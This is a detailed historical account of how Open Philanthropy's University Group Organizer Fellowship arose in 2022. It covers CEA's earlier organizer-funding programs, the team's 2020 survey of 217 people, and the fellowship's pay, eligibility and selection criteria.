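# How Open Philanthropy Came to Fund University Group Organizers: The Origins and Launch of Its Fellowship

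## The organizations involved and the team at Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, started the University Group Organizer Fellowship in 2022 to pay students and recent graduates to run university groups on effective altruism, AI safety and related subjects. Before then, much of the money for paid organizers had come through the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which gave up its own program for top universities as the fellowship started. In 2024 and 2025, Open Philanthropy handed the funding on to others.

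Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and act on them. Its members give to charities or choose careers in fields such as global health, farm animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes. In *Open Phil’s longtermist EA movement-building team is hiring*, Zabel and Rose (2022) estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people were significantly engaged with the movement. Longtermism, which is common among them, is the view that improving the long-run future, including by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority.

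A university group is a club that offers reading courses, talks and career advice on effective altruism or a related subject. Its organizer is the student or graduate who runs it, paid or unpaid. CEA is a charity that supports university, city and national groups and runs the effective altruism movement's conferences. *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* (Dalton, 2020) reports that CEA funded 20 groups that year, with new grants for Cambridge, Harvard, Yale and MIT, among others. The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) makes grants to projects that support the movement, and from 2021 it also paid some organizers.

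Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion by November 2025, when it took that name. It was also CEA's main funder and supported the EAIF. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds* reproduces Open Philanthropy's description of two grants, worth $7.8 million over two years, for the EAIF and the related Long-Term Future Fund to pass on to others. So whichever of the three bodies paid an organizer, at least part of the money usually came from the same source. The changes in 2022 were to who chose the organizers and on what terms.

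### The team and its budget

The fellowship belonged to a small team that looked for people who might work on AI safety research or pandemic prevention and helped them toward that work, because it thought longtermist projects lacked suitable people more than they lacked money. Zabel and Rose described the team as working "at one level of indirection", since it did not fund such work itself.

Nick Beckstead had looked after the area part-time until Claire Zabel, a former GiveWell research analyst, took over. Zabel (2022), in *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, dates the change to early 2019, but Coefficient Giving's staff page, *Claire Zabel*, says she led the area from 2018 to 2024. Bastian Stern began working with her in 2020. He had trained in philosophy, worked as an equities analyst, and been a contractor for Open Philanthropy since September 2018.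 As a student at Cambridge, he had founded its chapter of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, according to Levine (2019), in *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research*.

Eli Rose joined in June 2020 from an educational technology company in Boston and soon took on the survey described below. Asya Bergal followed in April 2021. She had done research at AI Impacts, and had traded and written software for a cryptocurrency hedge fund (Romero 2021, *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research (2021)*). Bergal split her time equally between AI and community-building, and also chaired the Long-Term Future Fund. Kasey Shibayama joined last, in August 2022. He had co-led the effective altruism club at Northwestern University, according to Coefficient Giving's *Kasey Shibayama*. At least two of the five had therefore led student groups themselves.

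All five were evaluating applications that August. Bergal told prospective applicants that each application had one primary evaluator, who generally consulted references or advisors at Open Philanthropy and at organizations close to it. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive, approved longtermist grants. A student's application therefore went through only a few people before a final decision, and those people knew the movement from the inside.

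The team went by several names, though its work changed less often. By the summer of 2022 it was called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", with "Longtermism" added to distinguish it from a new program that supported effective altruism for the sake of global health. It later dropped "effective altruism" from its name and became Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building.

The team committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. The 2021 figure comes to about $15 million for each of its four staff members. By March 10, 2022, the team had already committed more than $65 million for that year, though Zabel warned that a few unusually large grants accounted for part of this and that some details were not settled. Zabel did not consider the totals a good measure of success. She thought the best tenth of grants worth making did at least ten times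 as much good per dollar as the worst tenth.

### The survey of 217 people

Much of the team's confidence in student groups came from a survey it ran between September and November 2020. Rose (2021) published the results the following August in a series of posts, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*.

Respondents came by invitation only. Rose and Zabel asked well-connected advisors in fields such as AI safety, biosecurity and community-building to recommend people who were doing longtermist work or interested in it, and whose careers looked especially valuable. As a rough test, advisors were to consider whether they would give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to keep the person from being barred from the field. The team preferred people whose promise had become apparent since mid-2017. Zabel then adjusted the list based on her own judgment and a few other opinions.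 According to Open Philanthropy's account of the method, 217 of the 242 people invited responded in return for a $200 payment or donation, and responding probably took about three hours.

The survey assigned credit in two main ways. In an open question, respondents named the four factors since their teens that had most increased the good they could expect to do. They also rated a table of 34 organizations, pieces of writing and meeting places connected with effective altruism. An entry gained 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and lost the same amounts for the corresponding levels of hindrance. Respondents could choose "helped a lot" at most three times. An entry's share of the credit was its net points divided by the net points of all entries.

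A weighted version of this calculation first multiplied each rating by a weight representing the likely value of the respondent's career. A group that had "helped" someone with a weight of 20 gained 60 points, while the same answer from someone with a weight of 100 added 300. The weights came from a handful of advisors, who were often guessing. Open Philanthropy kept the weights private and stressed how uncertain they were.

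Bergal and Zabel wrote in August 2022 that, on the measure they thought best suited to the question, respondents gave EA groups 6–7% of all the credit that went to sources in or near the movement. Student groups received two thirds to three quarters of that, or roughly 4–5% of the total.

That share is larger than it sounds, because no entry in the table got more than 10% of the points. When respondents named influences without a list, EA groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice. EA groups dropped to fourth or seventh when people worked from the list, and Open Philanthropy could not fully explain the difference. The 4–5% also leaves out influences with no clear link to effective altruism, such as a supportive family or an altruistic temperament. These made up about half of the factors that people named in answer to the open question.

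The credit was also concentrated. Respondents mentioned 66 groups, but those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40% to 55% of the impact of groups of any kind.

| Groups | Share of all groups' impact, unweighted | Share, weighted by career value |
|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at 15 top universities | 56% | 61% |
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

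Subtracting the last row from the first leaves 20–23% for all the other university groups in the survey combined. Rose thought this might mean there was room to do much more at places like Princeton and MIT. The figures are consistent with that, but the gap could also exist because the four leading groups were older. Some of the other groups at top universities had started only in 2016 or later, so they had had less time to produce people an advisor would recommend.

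The more serious problem is that the survey included only people whose careers a funder's advisors already thought well of. Rose called the data "primarily" about success stories. It leaves out students who came to the same meetings and lost interest, and those who found the group off-putting and never came back. The 4–5% is therefore a share of the credit among people who stayed. Nobody can use it to calculate the chance that a group will change a member's career, or how many such careers a year of an organizer's pay would buy.

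Respondents also had to guess what would have become of them without a group. In a sample of 50 that Rose checked closely, about a fifth ranked their influences inconsistently from one part of the survey to another. They were answering a major funder of the movement under their own names. A fair number had founded or run the groups they credited, and some said that doing so was an important part of how the group had affected them. Those answers are evidence that running a group shapes the organizer, but not that it shapes the members.

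The survey has two further limits as evidence for paying organizers. Most of the influences in it dated from 2015 to 2018, so the results describe student groups as they were several years before the fellowship. The published results also do not compare groups with paid organizers to groups that relied on volunteers. Open Philanthropy had good reason to think, based on the survey, that some student groups had mattered a great deal to people it valued, but it could only guess whether money would produce more groups like those. Rose presented the results as one input among many and said that reasonable people might draw other lessons from the same data.

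### The 2021 call for proposals

The team first cited the survey publicly to justify a broader program. In *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects*, published on July 16, 2021, Bergal and Zabel (2021) invited applications from anyone who wanted to enlarge the community of people working to improve the long-term future. They noted that respondents had first encountered the movement's ideas at an average age of 20 but thought 16 would have been the best age, and that most of the impact of EA groups came from universities.

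The call covered programs for promising people aged 15 to 25, such as summer schools, workshops and scholarships, and content for large audiences, such as podcasts, videos and books. Its hypothetical examples included a free two-week summer school in Oxford and a $20,000 scholarship for undergraduates tied to a week-long course in Berkeley. Applicants began with a short pre-proposal and could get up to three months' funding to develop an idea. Total funding had no cap, and Bergal expected the number of promising applications, rather than cost, to be the limiting factor.

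The results after a year were small relative to the team's budget. The call drew 94 applications, of which about 24 were unrelated to effective altruism or longtermism. Of the other 70, the team funded 25, rejected 28 and referred 15 to the EAIF or the Long-Term Future Fund, according to Rose (2022), in *[AMA] Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects*. The grants totaled a little over $5 million, or about $200,000 each. They included funding for an essay contest on a book about existential risk, a new magazine, and translations into Portuguese and Japanese.

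This call was a precursor to the fellowship. In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited people to propose outreach projects, but none of its examples involved paying someone to run an ordinary student group. The fellowship, a standing program to fund organizers' time with its own application form, began in 2022. Open Philanthropy announced it together with the Century Fellowship, a selective two-year program for people early in their careers. The older call stayed open, but by August 2022 Rose was directing people who ran university groups to the new organizer fellowship.

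### Zabel's argument about time and money

Zabel explained the reasoning that connects the two programs in a strategy update published in March 2022. She wrote that in her first years in the job she had mostly asked whether a given project was good enough to fund, and that she had come to think this was the wrong way to spend her time.

Her first reason was that she had learned most of what there was to learn. She knew the main grantees well by then, and a funder learns much less from a fifth look at an organization than from the first. Research such as the survey suggested that past grants had mostly brought in promising people at a reasonable rate. Meanwhile, the money available for longtermist projects had risen steeply, which lowered the standard for new grants. A funder with plenty of money should accept any project that does more good than the least useful one it would otherwise fund,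 and that project was now less useful than before.

It followed that most of what the team was likely to consider would pass. More scrutiny would seldom change a decision, and the cases that took longest were the borderline ones, where a mistake in either direction did little harm. Projects that had once looked too expensive for what they achieved might now be worth funding. If money was plentiful and good projects were waiting, time was scarce for the people who understood the work, both at Open Philanthropy and among its grantees. The team should therefore spend less time judging proposals and more time creating programs people could apply to.

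For the new programs, the team began to ask how much good longtermist work would result from each hour it put in, where before it had asked mainly about each dollar. Zabel called this putting "time-effectiveness" before "cost-effectiveness". As an example, she compared scholarships with funding 80,000 Hours, which pays for skilled advisors to talk to people about their careers. A scholarship aims at the same result but takes very little of anyone's time. She accepted that it probably does less good per dollar, but thought it could still be the better choice because it does more per hour.

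The argument is sound, but it depends on the balance between money and people at the time. Zabel acknowledged this, saying she had no exchange rate between hours and dollars that she trusted and was offering a rule of thumb for the team's situation. If funding became scarce again, the same reasoning would favor closer scrutiny and cheaper projects. Her scholarship example also fits paying organizers poorly. A scholarship uses hardly any skilled labor, whereas a student group depends on the time of people who understand the ideas well, which she thought was scarce. Pay could let a capable student drop another job and spend more time on the group, but it could not give students that understanding.

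She was harder on her own record than on anyone else's. She thought she should have hired sooner, asked grantees for less information and pushed harder for promising bets when there was little evidence. But she also worried that a team giving away more money through more programs might drift toward whatever produced impressive numbers, such as a very large number of people funded, and do less of the slower work with a few exceptional individuals.

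In practice the change had already begun by March 2022, when the team's open programs included the outreach call, grants for developing university courses, early-career funding and undergraduate scholarships. Zabel expected the team to work more directly with community-building efforts aimed at undergraduates over the next few years. She also listed university AI safety groups among the projects on which the team might spend tens of millions of dollars more if it had the right staff.

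## CEA's programs for paying organizers, and why it gave up the top universities

### Community Building Grants

Before CEA started Community Building Grants, volunteers ran nearly all of the movement's local groups. The program gave people and groups money for part-time or full-time organizers in cities, countries and universities. Harri Besceli ran it from 2018. Recipients did not become CEA employees, and each grant covered only a year.

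In August 2020, CEA closed the program to new applicants to assess and improve it. It kept renewing existing grants and considered a few urgent new cases. The main difficulty was staff time. CEA had found strong organizers that year through open hiring rounds for New York and Cambridge, but each round took a lot of work, and staff were already busy with renewals and inquiries.

When the program reopened in 2021, CEA announced that Besceli was stepping down and sharply narrowed the program to 16 cities and countries and 17 "focus universities". It chose the cities and countries that already had the most highly engaged members. It picked the universities mainly for their record of producing influential graduates, such as Nobel laureates, politicians and major philanthropists, but gave some weight to rankings, to regions of growing global influence, and to each group's record and plans. Thirteen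 of the universities were in the United States, three were in the United Kingdom, and the other was the University of Hong Kong.

Organizers anywhere else had to apply to the EAIF, so an organizer at Princeton applied to CEA and one at Cornell to the EAIF. Until then, the EAIF had not paid people to run local groups because CEA did so. Buck Shlegeris, an EAIF fund manager and chief technology officer of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, assessed most of these applications. The EAIF usually asked CEA for its opinion but made its own decisions. The two funders expected to use roughly similar criteria.

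One reader asked why CEA did not simply hire more staff and cover more places, since turning groups away looked like lost impact. CEA replied that it could not hire, test and expand all at once, and that working out a good model in a few places first would let it grow faster later. Another reader thought the large city groups would do fine with money alone and that places like Warsaw and Austin needed the help more. CEA agreed that such cities might have just as much potential, but about half of the largest communities had no paid organizer yet, and it wanted to fix that first.

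### Growth in 2021

According to CEA's *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400% in the past year*, 13 of the 17 focus universities had funding for at least one organizer in the 2021–2022 school year, up from 6 the year before. CEA had approved 24 new grants, which together paid for 7.4 full-time equivalents (FTE), a measure that counts part-time work as a fraction of a full-time job.

The average grant therefore paid for about 0.3 of a full-time position, or roughly 12 hours of a 40-hour week. Only one of the 24 grants, at Cambridge, paid for a full-time organizer. At Columbia, four people shared 0.75 of a full-time position. CEA thought the money had led students to spend more time on their groups, and it expected the part-time grants to prepare some of them for full-time work.

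In mid-November, a reader asked for the total staffing at each focus university, including earlier grants. The figures in CEA's answer add up to about 17 FTE, more than half of it at Cambridge (3.5), Oxford (2), Berkeley (1.9) and Yale (1.9). The EAIF paid for 1 FTE of Berkeley's total, so the division between the two funders was not strict. Princeton, Caltech and Hong Kong had nobody. CEA believed that each of the 17 universities could use at least 2 FTE, which only Cambridge and Oxford had reached. If that was right, too few suitable people wanted the job, and more money alone would not have solved the problem.

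CEA had spent the summer trying to find such people. It paid potential organizers to take an eight-week remote course and held retreats in the United States and Britain. It roughly guessed that a remote program like this could add one FTE of organizing for about 200 hours of its staff's time, but was quite unsure of the figure. As the number of interested students grew, CEA raised its standard for new grants and warned that some grants from earlier that summer might no longer be competitive.

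### The Campus Specialist program

CEA launched the Campus Specialist program in the fall of 2021 to replace Community Building Grants for university groups. In a public announcement posted by mid-December, CEA listed the faults of the earlier grants and apologized for them. It said it had lacked a clear strategy for university groups and a systematic way to share new ideas among them, and had not supported or listened to organizers enough. One-year grants made long-term planning hard, and some recipients had suffered from fear of losing both their income and their career if they missed standards that CEA had never made clear. Others had only part-time funding and needed a second job.

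CEA's main remedy was to employ organizers itself. A Campus Specialist would get at least two years' employment, health insurance, a dedicated advisor and £2,000 for personal development. Someone with no work experience would start on $66,900–$80,000 in the United States or £42,200–£46,300 in the United Kingdom. If CEA ended the job early for poor performance, it would pay a further six months' salary. Specialists could spend 30% of their time on other work, such as research or a start-up. CEA also offered paid internships to students who had not yet graduated.

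Joan Gass, one of CEA's leaders, promoted the program in a talk and in the announcement. Alex Holness-Tofts led hiring. Will Payne, who had been a contractor, and Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who worked part-time, joined to manage the specialists. Huw Thomas also worked on the focus-university team.

Each specialist was to build a "Campus Centre", a mature group with office space, full-time staff and dozens of engaged students. In its *Campus Specialist* job description, CEA asked for someone who could manage a dozen or more volunteers and several full-time staff. CEA wanted at least a dozen of these centers by 2024, and hoped each would help eight or more people a year start careers focused on the world's most important problems.

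Eight was not a large number for the best groups, since CEA thought the top campuses already produced eight to ten such people a year, before subtracting those who would have taken the same path anyway. It was more ambitious to seek the same result at a dozen universities, several of which had barely any staff. CEA also measured progress by counting "highly engaged" people, meaning those who understood the movement's principles, reasoned well and were taking significant actions such as making career plans. This was easier to achieve than a career, because a student could meet that description and still end up in an ordinary job. In a later pilot with a few universities, CEA again aimed for eight or more highly engaged members graduating from each group per year, this time by 2027.

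CEA also estimated that each year of a specialist's work was worth about $80 million. It assumed that a specialist produced ten highly engaged graduates a year, that each created an extra $2 million of value annually over a 40-year career, and that value counted for 20% less with each year of delay. The arithmetic is roughly right. At that discount rate, $2 million a year for 40 years is worth about $10 million today, so ten graduates are worth about $100 million, or $83 million if their careers start a year later.

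The $2 million is much harder to defend. CEA took it from a rough estimate by 80,000 Hours that a person in one of the most impactful roles creates millions of dollars of value a year, then applied it to every highly engaged graduate, though most would not get such a role. CEA did say that allowing for what people would have done anyway would cut the total several-fold. Even a total a hundred times smaller would exceed a specialist's salary, so the job could be worth funding even if the estimate was far too high. But the estimate gave CEA little help in deciding which universities or which kind of support to pay for.

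In the announcement, two people who helped decide on funding elsewhere supported the program's premise. Zabel wrote that she generally advised strong community-builders to do this work even if they could otherwise earn enough to donate more than $500,000 a year. Shlegeris thought there was an 80% chance that students suited to organizing should spend at least one full-time year's worth of their degree on it, if they were at a suitable university whose group had less than two FTE.

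### Objections to the program

Several readers objected that CEA was favoring a few elite universities. One pointed out that about a third of Nobel prizes in the United States had gone to people with first degrees from outside the world's top 100 universities. The reader added that the honors college at Penn State, a public university, has about half as many undergraduates as Princeton, with similar admission-test scores. Another replied that if 100 of some 30,000 universities account for the other two thirds, talent is still very concentrated, and a small program should go where it is most concentrated.

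Other critics worried more about who would be left out. Attending a top American or British university is harder for a French or German student than for a local student, so a program based at those universities sets a higher bar for foreigners. One reader feared that employing people from a few such universities would leave CEA unrepresentative of a worldwide movement.

CEA replied that it had considered what graduates went on to do as well as rankings, and that specialists did not need to have attended a focus university. Its groups team gave focus universities about half of its attention and less than half of its grant money, and supported groups elsewhere in other ways. CEA also planned to compare its programs by the number of highly engaged people each produced per full-time-equivalent staff member, which might lead it to change the list of focus universities. At the time, most focus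 universities had no specialist, so the list was not keeping qualified applicants from finding a place.

That was a fair answer about how CEA divided its resources, but, as the reader pointed out, it did not address their worry about representation. CEA later added that about 14 of its roughly 18 recent full-time hires had come through open applications. The case for the list also had a gap. A university's famous graduates show where influential people have studied, but not where a paid organizer would change the most careers, which CEA needed to know.

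The little evidence CEA published on that question does not favor elite universities much. *CEA Groups Q4 '21 & Q1 '22 update* (Rothman and Gledhill, 2022) mentions an internal analysis that found the impact of EA Israel, one of the strongest city and national groups, comparable to that of EA Oxford, one of the strong groups at focus universities. The update compares only this pair and gives no figures, but it suggests that one of the best groups outside the focus universities could be worth as much as a strong group at one of them.

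The scale of the spending drew another objection. CEA had said that a specialist might manage a multi-million-dollar budget within three years. A commenter from One for the World, which also worked with students, calculated that this could mean $17 million to $54 million a year across the 17 universities. The commenter objected that the approach had no track record and that spending on that scale could eclipse every other organization on campus. A member of CEA's specialist team replied to a similar question that CEA would fund $3 million a year for one campus if there was a good use for it, and that one group was already looking to spend about $1 million. Possible uses included scholarships, coworking space, weekly mini-conferences and a staff of ten.

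### Why CEA ended the program

CEA announced in 2022 that it was giving up the Campus Specialist program and the internships. The head of its groups team, probably Joan Gass, wrote the announcement. It links to the update that Rothman and Gledhill published on April 7, so it came out after that, most likely in the spring or summer. CEA referred organizers who wanted pay to Open Philanthropy's two new fellowships, which had started partly to replace CEA's funding. Bergal and Zabel, whose team was taking over, had commented on a draft of the announcement.

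CEA called the change tactical and "not a signal about impact". Its main reason was that it had tried to serve three kinds of group at once (focus university groups, new university groups, and groups in key cities and countries), and their organizers needed different things. Demand for basic support at the focus universities had more than tripled in a year, and the team was growing just to keep up. The team's head had spent so much time hiring that too little was left to visit campuses and learn what organizers there needed.

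CEA had designed the program partly because organizers said they wanted more management and career stability before they would consider full-time work. Demand for the jobs was high, but weekly remote management calls helped less than CEA had hoped. Some of the team were more interested in work that fitted better elsewhere, such as building AI safety as a field or starting projects on campus themselves. CEA thought someone who had run a very successful campus center might be the right person to support others, but such people were only beginning to emerge.

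CEA also worried that appearing to "own" support for groups discouraged others from trying new things. The commenter from One for the World had raised much the same concern at the launch. CEA now believed there was some evidence that it had crowded out experiments at the focus universities that year, but it gave no example.

Finally, CEA thought Open Philanthropy was the better funder for this work, especially if the aim was to turn some groups into independent organizations, as had happened in Cambridge and at Stanford. It credited Open Philanthropy with a strong record of helping new organizations start and encouraging people to be more ambitious.

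Divided attention is the best supported of these reasons, because CEA could point to what had happened to its workload. The argument about Open Philanthropy covers only part of what CEA was giving up. A grantmaker could replace an organizer's pay, but CEA had also offered a job with a manager and two years of security. CEA had found its remote management inadequate but reported no problem with the security, which organizers had asked for and earlier grants had not provided. CEA hoped organizers would get non-financial help from the Global Challenges Project, which trained and advised them, and perhaps from the student groups at Cambridge and Stanford or from Lightcone, which had hosted a winter retreat.

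CEA counted some achievements from roughly the second half of 2021: the team had assessed more than 50 funding applications, answered 200 requests for calls and hosted 125 people at retreats. It also believed that at least 10 part-time organizers at top universities would not have taken up the work otherwise.

### The January 2022 surveys

CEA also cited two surveys in which organizers rated its support below that of other people and organizations. In January 2022, it asked some full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate how useful they found 13 kinds of CEA support and 8 kinds from elsewhere, on a scale of 1 to 7. CEA's support averaged 4.2 and the other support 5.1. It asked similar questions of people from earlier-stage groups who had attended its January summit, and their ratings averaged 4.8 for CEA's support and 5.4 for other support.

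Calls with CEA staff were rated lower than calls with others, including Zabel and Shlegeris. The full-time organizers rated EAIF funding 5.8 and CEA's funding for interns 5.0. That fits CEA's view that someone else should provide the money, although the better-rated funder was the EAIF, not Open Philanthropy.

CEA itself advised caution about the averages. It had divided its own support into finer categories, which may have lowered its average. Some of its retreats were meant to excite less involved organizers, not the experienced people answering the first survey. A low average is also not a serious problem if each service is very useful to a few people and easy for the rest to ignore. CEA's total score in the first survey was higher, 246 points to 201, but it had also asked about more of its own services. In the second survey it was behind on the total as well as the average, with 297 points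 to 345.

The first survey was also very small. Dividing the point totals by the averages gives about 59 ratings for CEA's 13 kinds of support and 39 for the other 8, or fewer than five per item on average, so one dissatisfied organizer could have noticeably shifted the result. Respondents could answer anonymously, but with so few of them, this may not have protected them much, and they were rating people who decided on their funding. The second survey's results point in the same direction, which makes the gap more believable. CEA could not learn from either survey whether to improve its support or withdraw it, and had to decide that for other reasons.

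### What CEA kept

CEA kept the work it thought it did best, including the University Group Accelerator Program for new groups, which Jessica McCurdy, a former organizer at Yale, had joined CEA to build. The program offered organizers a stipend, regular calls, a sample semester plan and help running a first introductory course. Seven groups joined the pilot in fall 2021, and 105 students completed a course through them. Participants rated their likelihood of recommending the program at 9.1 out of 10. About 30 groups joined the following spring, with more than 60 organizers and 12 mentors.

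Community Building Grants also continued for cities and countries under Rob Gledhill. He had started in September 2021 by calling 22 recipients to ask what they needed. Over the following two quarters, the program funded 8.3 full-time-equivalent positions and helped with hiring in nine places. Its net promoter score, the percentage of enthusiastic respondents minus the percentage of unhappy ones, rose from +28 to +65. Any group could still apply to CEA for money to cover small expenses such as food, books and events. CEA made 75 of these grants in the first quarter of 2022 and usually answered applications within three days.

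CEA kept paying some university organizers, even at the focus universities. Berkeley and Georgetown had been in the accelerator's pilot, and Hong Kong joined in the spring. According to *EA Organization Updates May June 2022* (2022), the accelerator was again taking applications that summer and still offered stipends to main organizers. In 2023, CEA considered limiting the stipends to those who needed them, because participants could by then also apply to Open Philanthropy's fellowship.

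## The fellowship at launch: terms, selection and reasons

Open Philanthropy was taking applications for the fellowship by mid-April 2022. CEA described both of Open Philanthropy's new programs as already launched when it announced that it was leaving the focus universities. The list of posts by CEA's *Uni Groups Team* on the Effective Altruism Forum dates that announcement to April 13. *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose 2024) gives the start as mid-2022, which looks like a rounded date.

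Bergal and Zabel posted the full public explanation almost four months later, around the start of August, and took written questions from August 4 to 6. Bergal's answers cover many practical points that the announcement left out. She also offered organizers ten-minute calls that week.

### What changed from CEA's program

CEA had chosen 17 focus universities for its Campus Specialist program, but Open Philanthropy accepted organizers from any college or university, except in a few countries where it found grants too sensitive or too difficult to make. Applicants did not need to have a particular university in mind. A student in Singapore asked whether the country was excluded, as a footnote on the fellowship's web page seemed to imply. Bergal replied that the footnote was left over from a page about CEA's grants for cities and countries, and deleted it.

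The team also wanted to expand beyond effective altruism groups and fund groups on AI safety, existential risk (threats such as human extinction), forecasting, and rationality (the study of how to reason and decide well). Groups focused mainly on present-day problems such as global poverty could still apply, although the money came from Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget. Bergal and Zabel also posted the announcement on LessWrong, a site about reasoning and AI, noting that Bergal wanted to fund more rationality groups. Later in August, Rose again invited AI safety and rationality groups to apply and extended the invitation to groups outside the English-speaking West.

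Unlike CEA's earlier support, the fellowship included no mentoring, retreats or other hands-on help, at least at first. Open Philanthropy planned to refer organizers elsewhere for that, including to CEA's accelerator. Bergal listed several useful jobs that nobody was clearly responsible for, such as writing materials for groups on subjects other than effective altruism, guiding new organizers in person at the start of the year, and finding people who could start new groups. Anyone could ask the team to fund such a project, but the team would be selective. Bergal thought bad advice to organizers could easily do harm, and the team wanted newcomers to prove themselves on a small scale first.

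### Pay

Open Philanthropy quoted pay as a full-time yearly amount and prorated it for part-time work. The starting ranges below come from an early version of the program's web page. That version links to the August announcement, so it dates from after the April launch, when the rates may have been different.

| Organizer | Full-time pay per year | Approximate pay per hour | Pay for 300 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
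| US undergraduate | $45,000–$80,000 | $22–$38 | $6,500–$11,500 |
| US non-undergraduate | $60,000–$95,000 | $29–$46 | $8,700–$13,700 |
| UK undergraduate | £31,800–£47,800 | £15–£23 | £4,600–£6,900 |
| UK non-undergraduate | £35,800–£55,900 | £17–£27 | £5,200–£8,100 |

The hourly figures assume a working year of 2,080 hours (52 weeks of 40 hours). This is a common convention in the United States, but Open Philanthropy may have used a different one. Three hundred hours is ten hours a week for 30 weeks, which a student could plausibly work during term.

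The yearly figures were for full-time work, which confused some readers. A former group leader doubted that most undergraduates could put in 40 hours a week. Bergal agreed, said that most grants were for 15 hours a week or less, and promised to make this clearer on the page. Another reader spread a full-time amount over 15 hours a week and concluded that British undergraduates were getting about £50 an hour. Someone then pointed out that the amount was reduced for part-timers. An American undergraduate on the top rate, $80,000 a year for full-time work, would have received about $17,300 for working 15 hours a week for 30 weeks.

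Groups could also get money for expenses, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year, and full-time organizers in the United States received a further $14,050 for health insurance. Graduates' pay was close to what CEA had offered its specialists, but came without the two years' security. Open Philanthropy later stated that recipients were neither its employees nor its contractors. People considering a full-time career on campus had more reason to mind these terms than students organizing for ten hours a week.

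### The Century Fellowship

The Century Fellowship was meant partly for those people. According to Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship*, it paid at least $100,000 a year for two years, plus $10,000 a year for personal development. Fellows who supported student groups also got $100,000 a year for group expenses. They had to work full-time, which ruled out nearly all undergraduates. Bergal said one of the original reasons for the program was to make community-building a more viable career, but the program was also open to researchers and people starting organizations. Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort* lists Julia Karbing, who had run the Oxford group for a year, and Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had helped manage CEA's specialists. Open Philanthropy stopped accepting applications in September 2023, after deciding that shorter grants, or grants for specific activities, made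 more sense in almost all cases.

### How the team chose organizers

Bergal looked mainly for four things in an organizer. Organizers should be open-minded and "truth-seeking", which roughly means caring more about finding out what is true than about winning people over. They should understand the group's subject well, or at least know the gaps in their knowledge, and have enough social skill not to put people off. Bergal later added the fourth requirement, caring about the group's aims, after a reader objected that the other three could describe a friendly, hardworking philosopher who behaved no more ethically than anyone else.

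Ambition was only on a second list of desirable qualities, along with conscientiousness, friendliness, good strategic judgment and being sharp in conversation. Bergal thought an ambitious organizer with a poor grasp of the ideas could be worse than an unambitious one, because the ambitious one would misrepresent the ideas to more students and put some of them off, possibly including those the group most needed. When a reader asked which quality existing organizers needed more of, she chose truth-seeking and said it was not a close call, since there had already been a big push toward ambition. She did want people running local rationality groups to be more ambitious.

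Bergal preferred a small core of members who had good discussions to a group that was always trying to attract more people, though she thought outreach deserved substantial time, especially early in the year. When asked why effective altruism struggled to build a mainstream following, she said she did not think it was trying very hard to and was not sure it should. She was looking for organizers more like good seminar leaders than the specialists CEA had wanted, who could manage a large team.

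She relaxed the standards for truth-seeking and understanding when a group already had a strong core organizer who wanted the applicant on board, when the applicant would mostly handle logistics and have little contact with students, or when the university was geographically and culturally far from the movement's centers. In such places, fewer people had heard the ideas, a better organizer was less likely to turn up in the next few years, and a weak one would have less effect on the wider movement.

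Applicants did not need organizing experience. Bergal urged anyone who spent more than five hours a semester on a student group to consider applying. Any number of people from one group could get funding, and a leader could request money for helpers who worked less than ten hours a week, so those helpers did not have to apply separately. Rejected applicants could reapply, but the team would not usually consider the same person again within three months unless something significant had changed. The evaluators relied most on outside advisors for subjects they knew less well.

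By the time of the announcement, the team had directly evaluated 78 organizers and offered funding to 47 of them, or 60%. Bergal took this to mean that most applicants met her criteria. In the 2021 outreach call, the team had funded just over a third of the relevant applications, but the two rates are hard to compare. People applying to the outreach call were often proposing something new, whereas the organizers CEA was sending to the fellowship already worked at top universities. Bergal and Zabel did not say how many of the 47 came from elsewhere, ran groups on subjects other than effective altruism, or benefited from the relaxed standards, so the figure does not show how far the fellowship had moved beyond the people CEA was already paying.

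### Why fund groups outside effective altruism?

Zabel thought that longtermists used effective altruism to recruit people largely because they had come to longtermism that way themselves. They knew the philosophical route well, found it convincing, and had spent years building it up. She doubted that people who had never heard of effective altruism, but had just become convinced that AI might soon pose an enormous danger, would start by interesting students in a general philosophy of doing good. She thought they would more likely go straight to people who might work on AI and warn them.

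She also thought that many students did not need the philosophy. Most people already believe that human extinction would be terrible and worth preventing, as the plots of many science fiction films suggest. Others might accept the philosophy but want to focus on one subject or skill, and so get little from a general group. Farm animal welfare and global health had long attracted valuable people who were not committed effective altruists, and she saw no reason why work on AI or pandemics should be different.

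In the team's experience, groups did best when their organizers knew the subject well and were excited by it. If some of the best potential organizers cared about AI but had no great interest in effective altruism, a program that funded only effective altruism groups would miss them.

The argument about organizers is the most practical of these. The films are weaker evidence, since many people enjoy stories about saving the world without wanting a career in biosecurity. The team had no track record with clubs for topics such as AI safety or forecasting, and its survey of effective altruism groups could not show that these clubs would have similar effects. Bergal acknowledged this. She knew of few such groups, one promising example being the new Harvard AI Safety Team, and thought the lack of experience was a reason to try them.

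### Is higher pay worth the money?

Zabel wanted to make community-building "a highly compelling career path". Organizers had to learn difficult subjects at a young age, lead discussions with very bright students, manage their peers, run large events and deal with awkward personal problems, usually while studying for a degree and without a full-time manager. Those who did it well could often find work with more prestige and security. The survey suggested to her that their achievements justified paying them properly.

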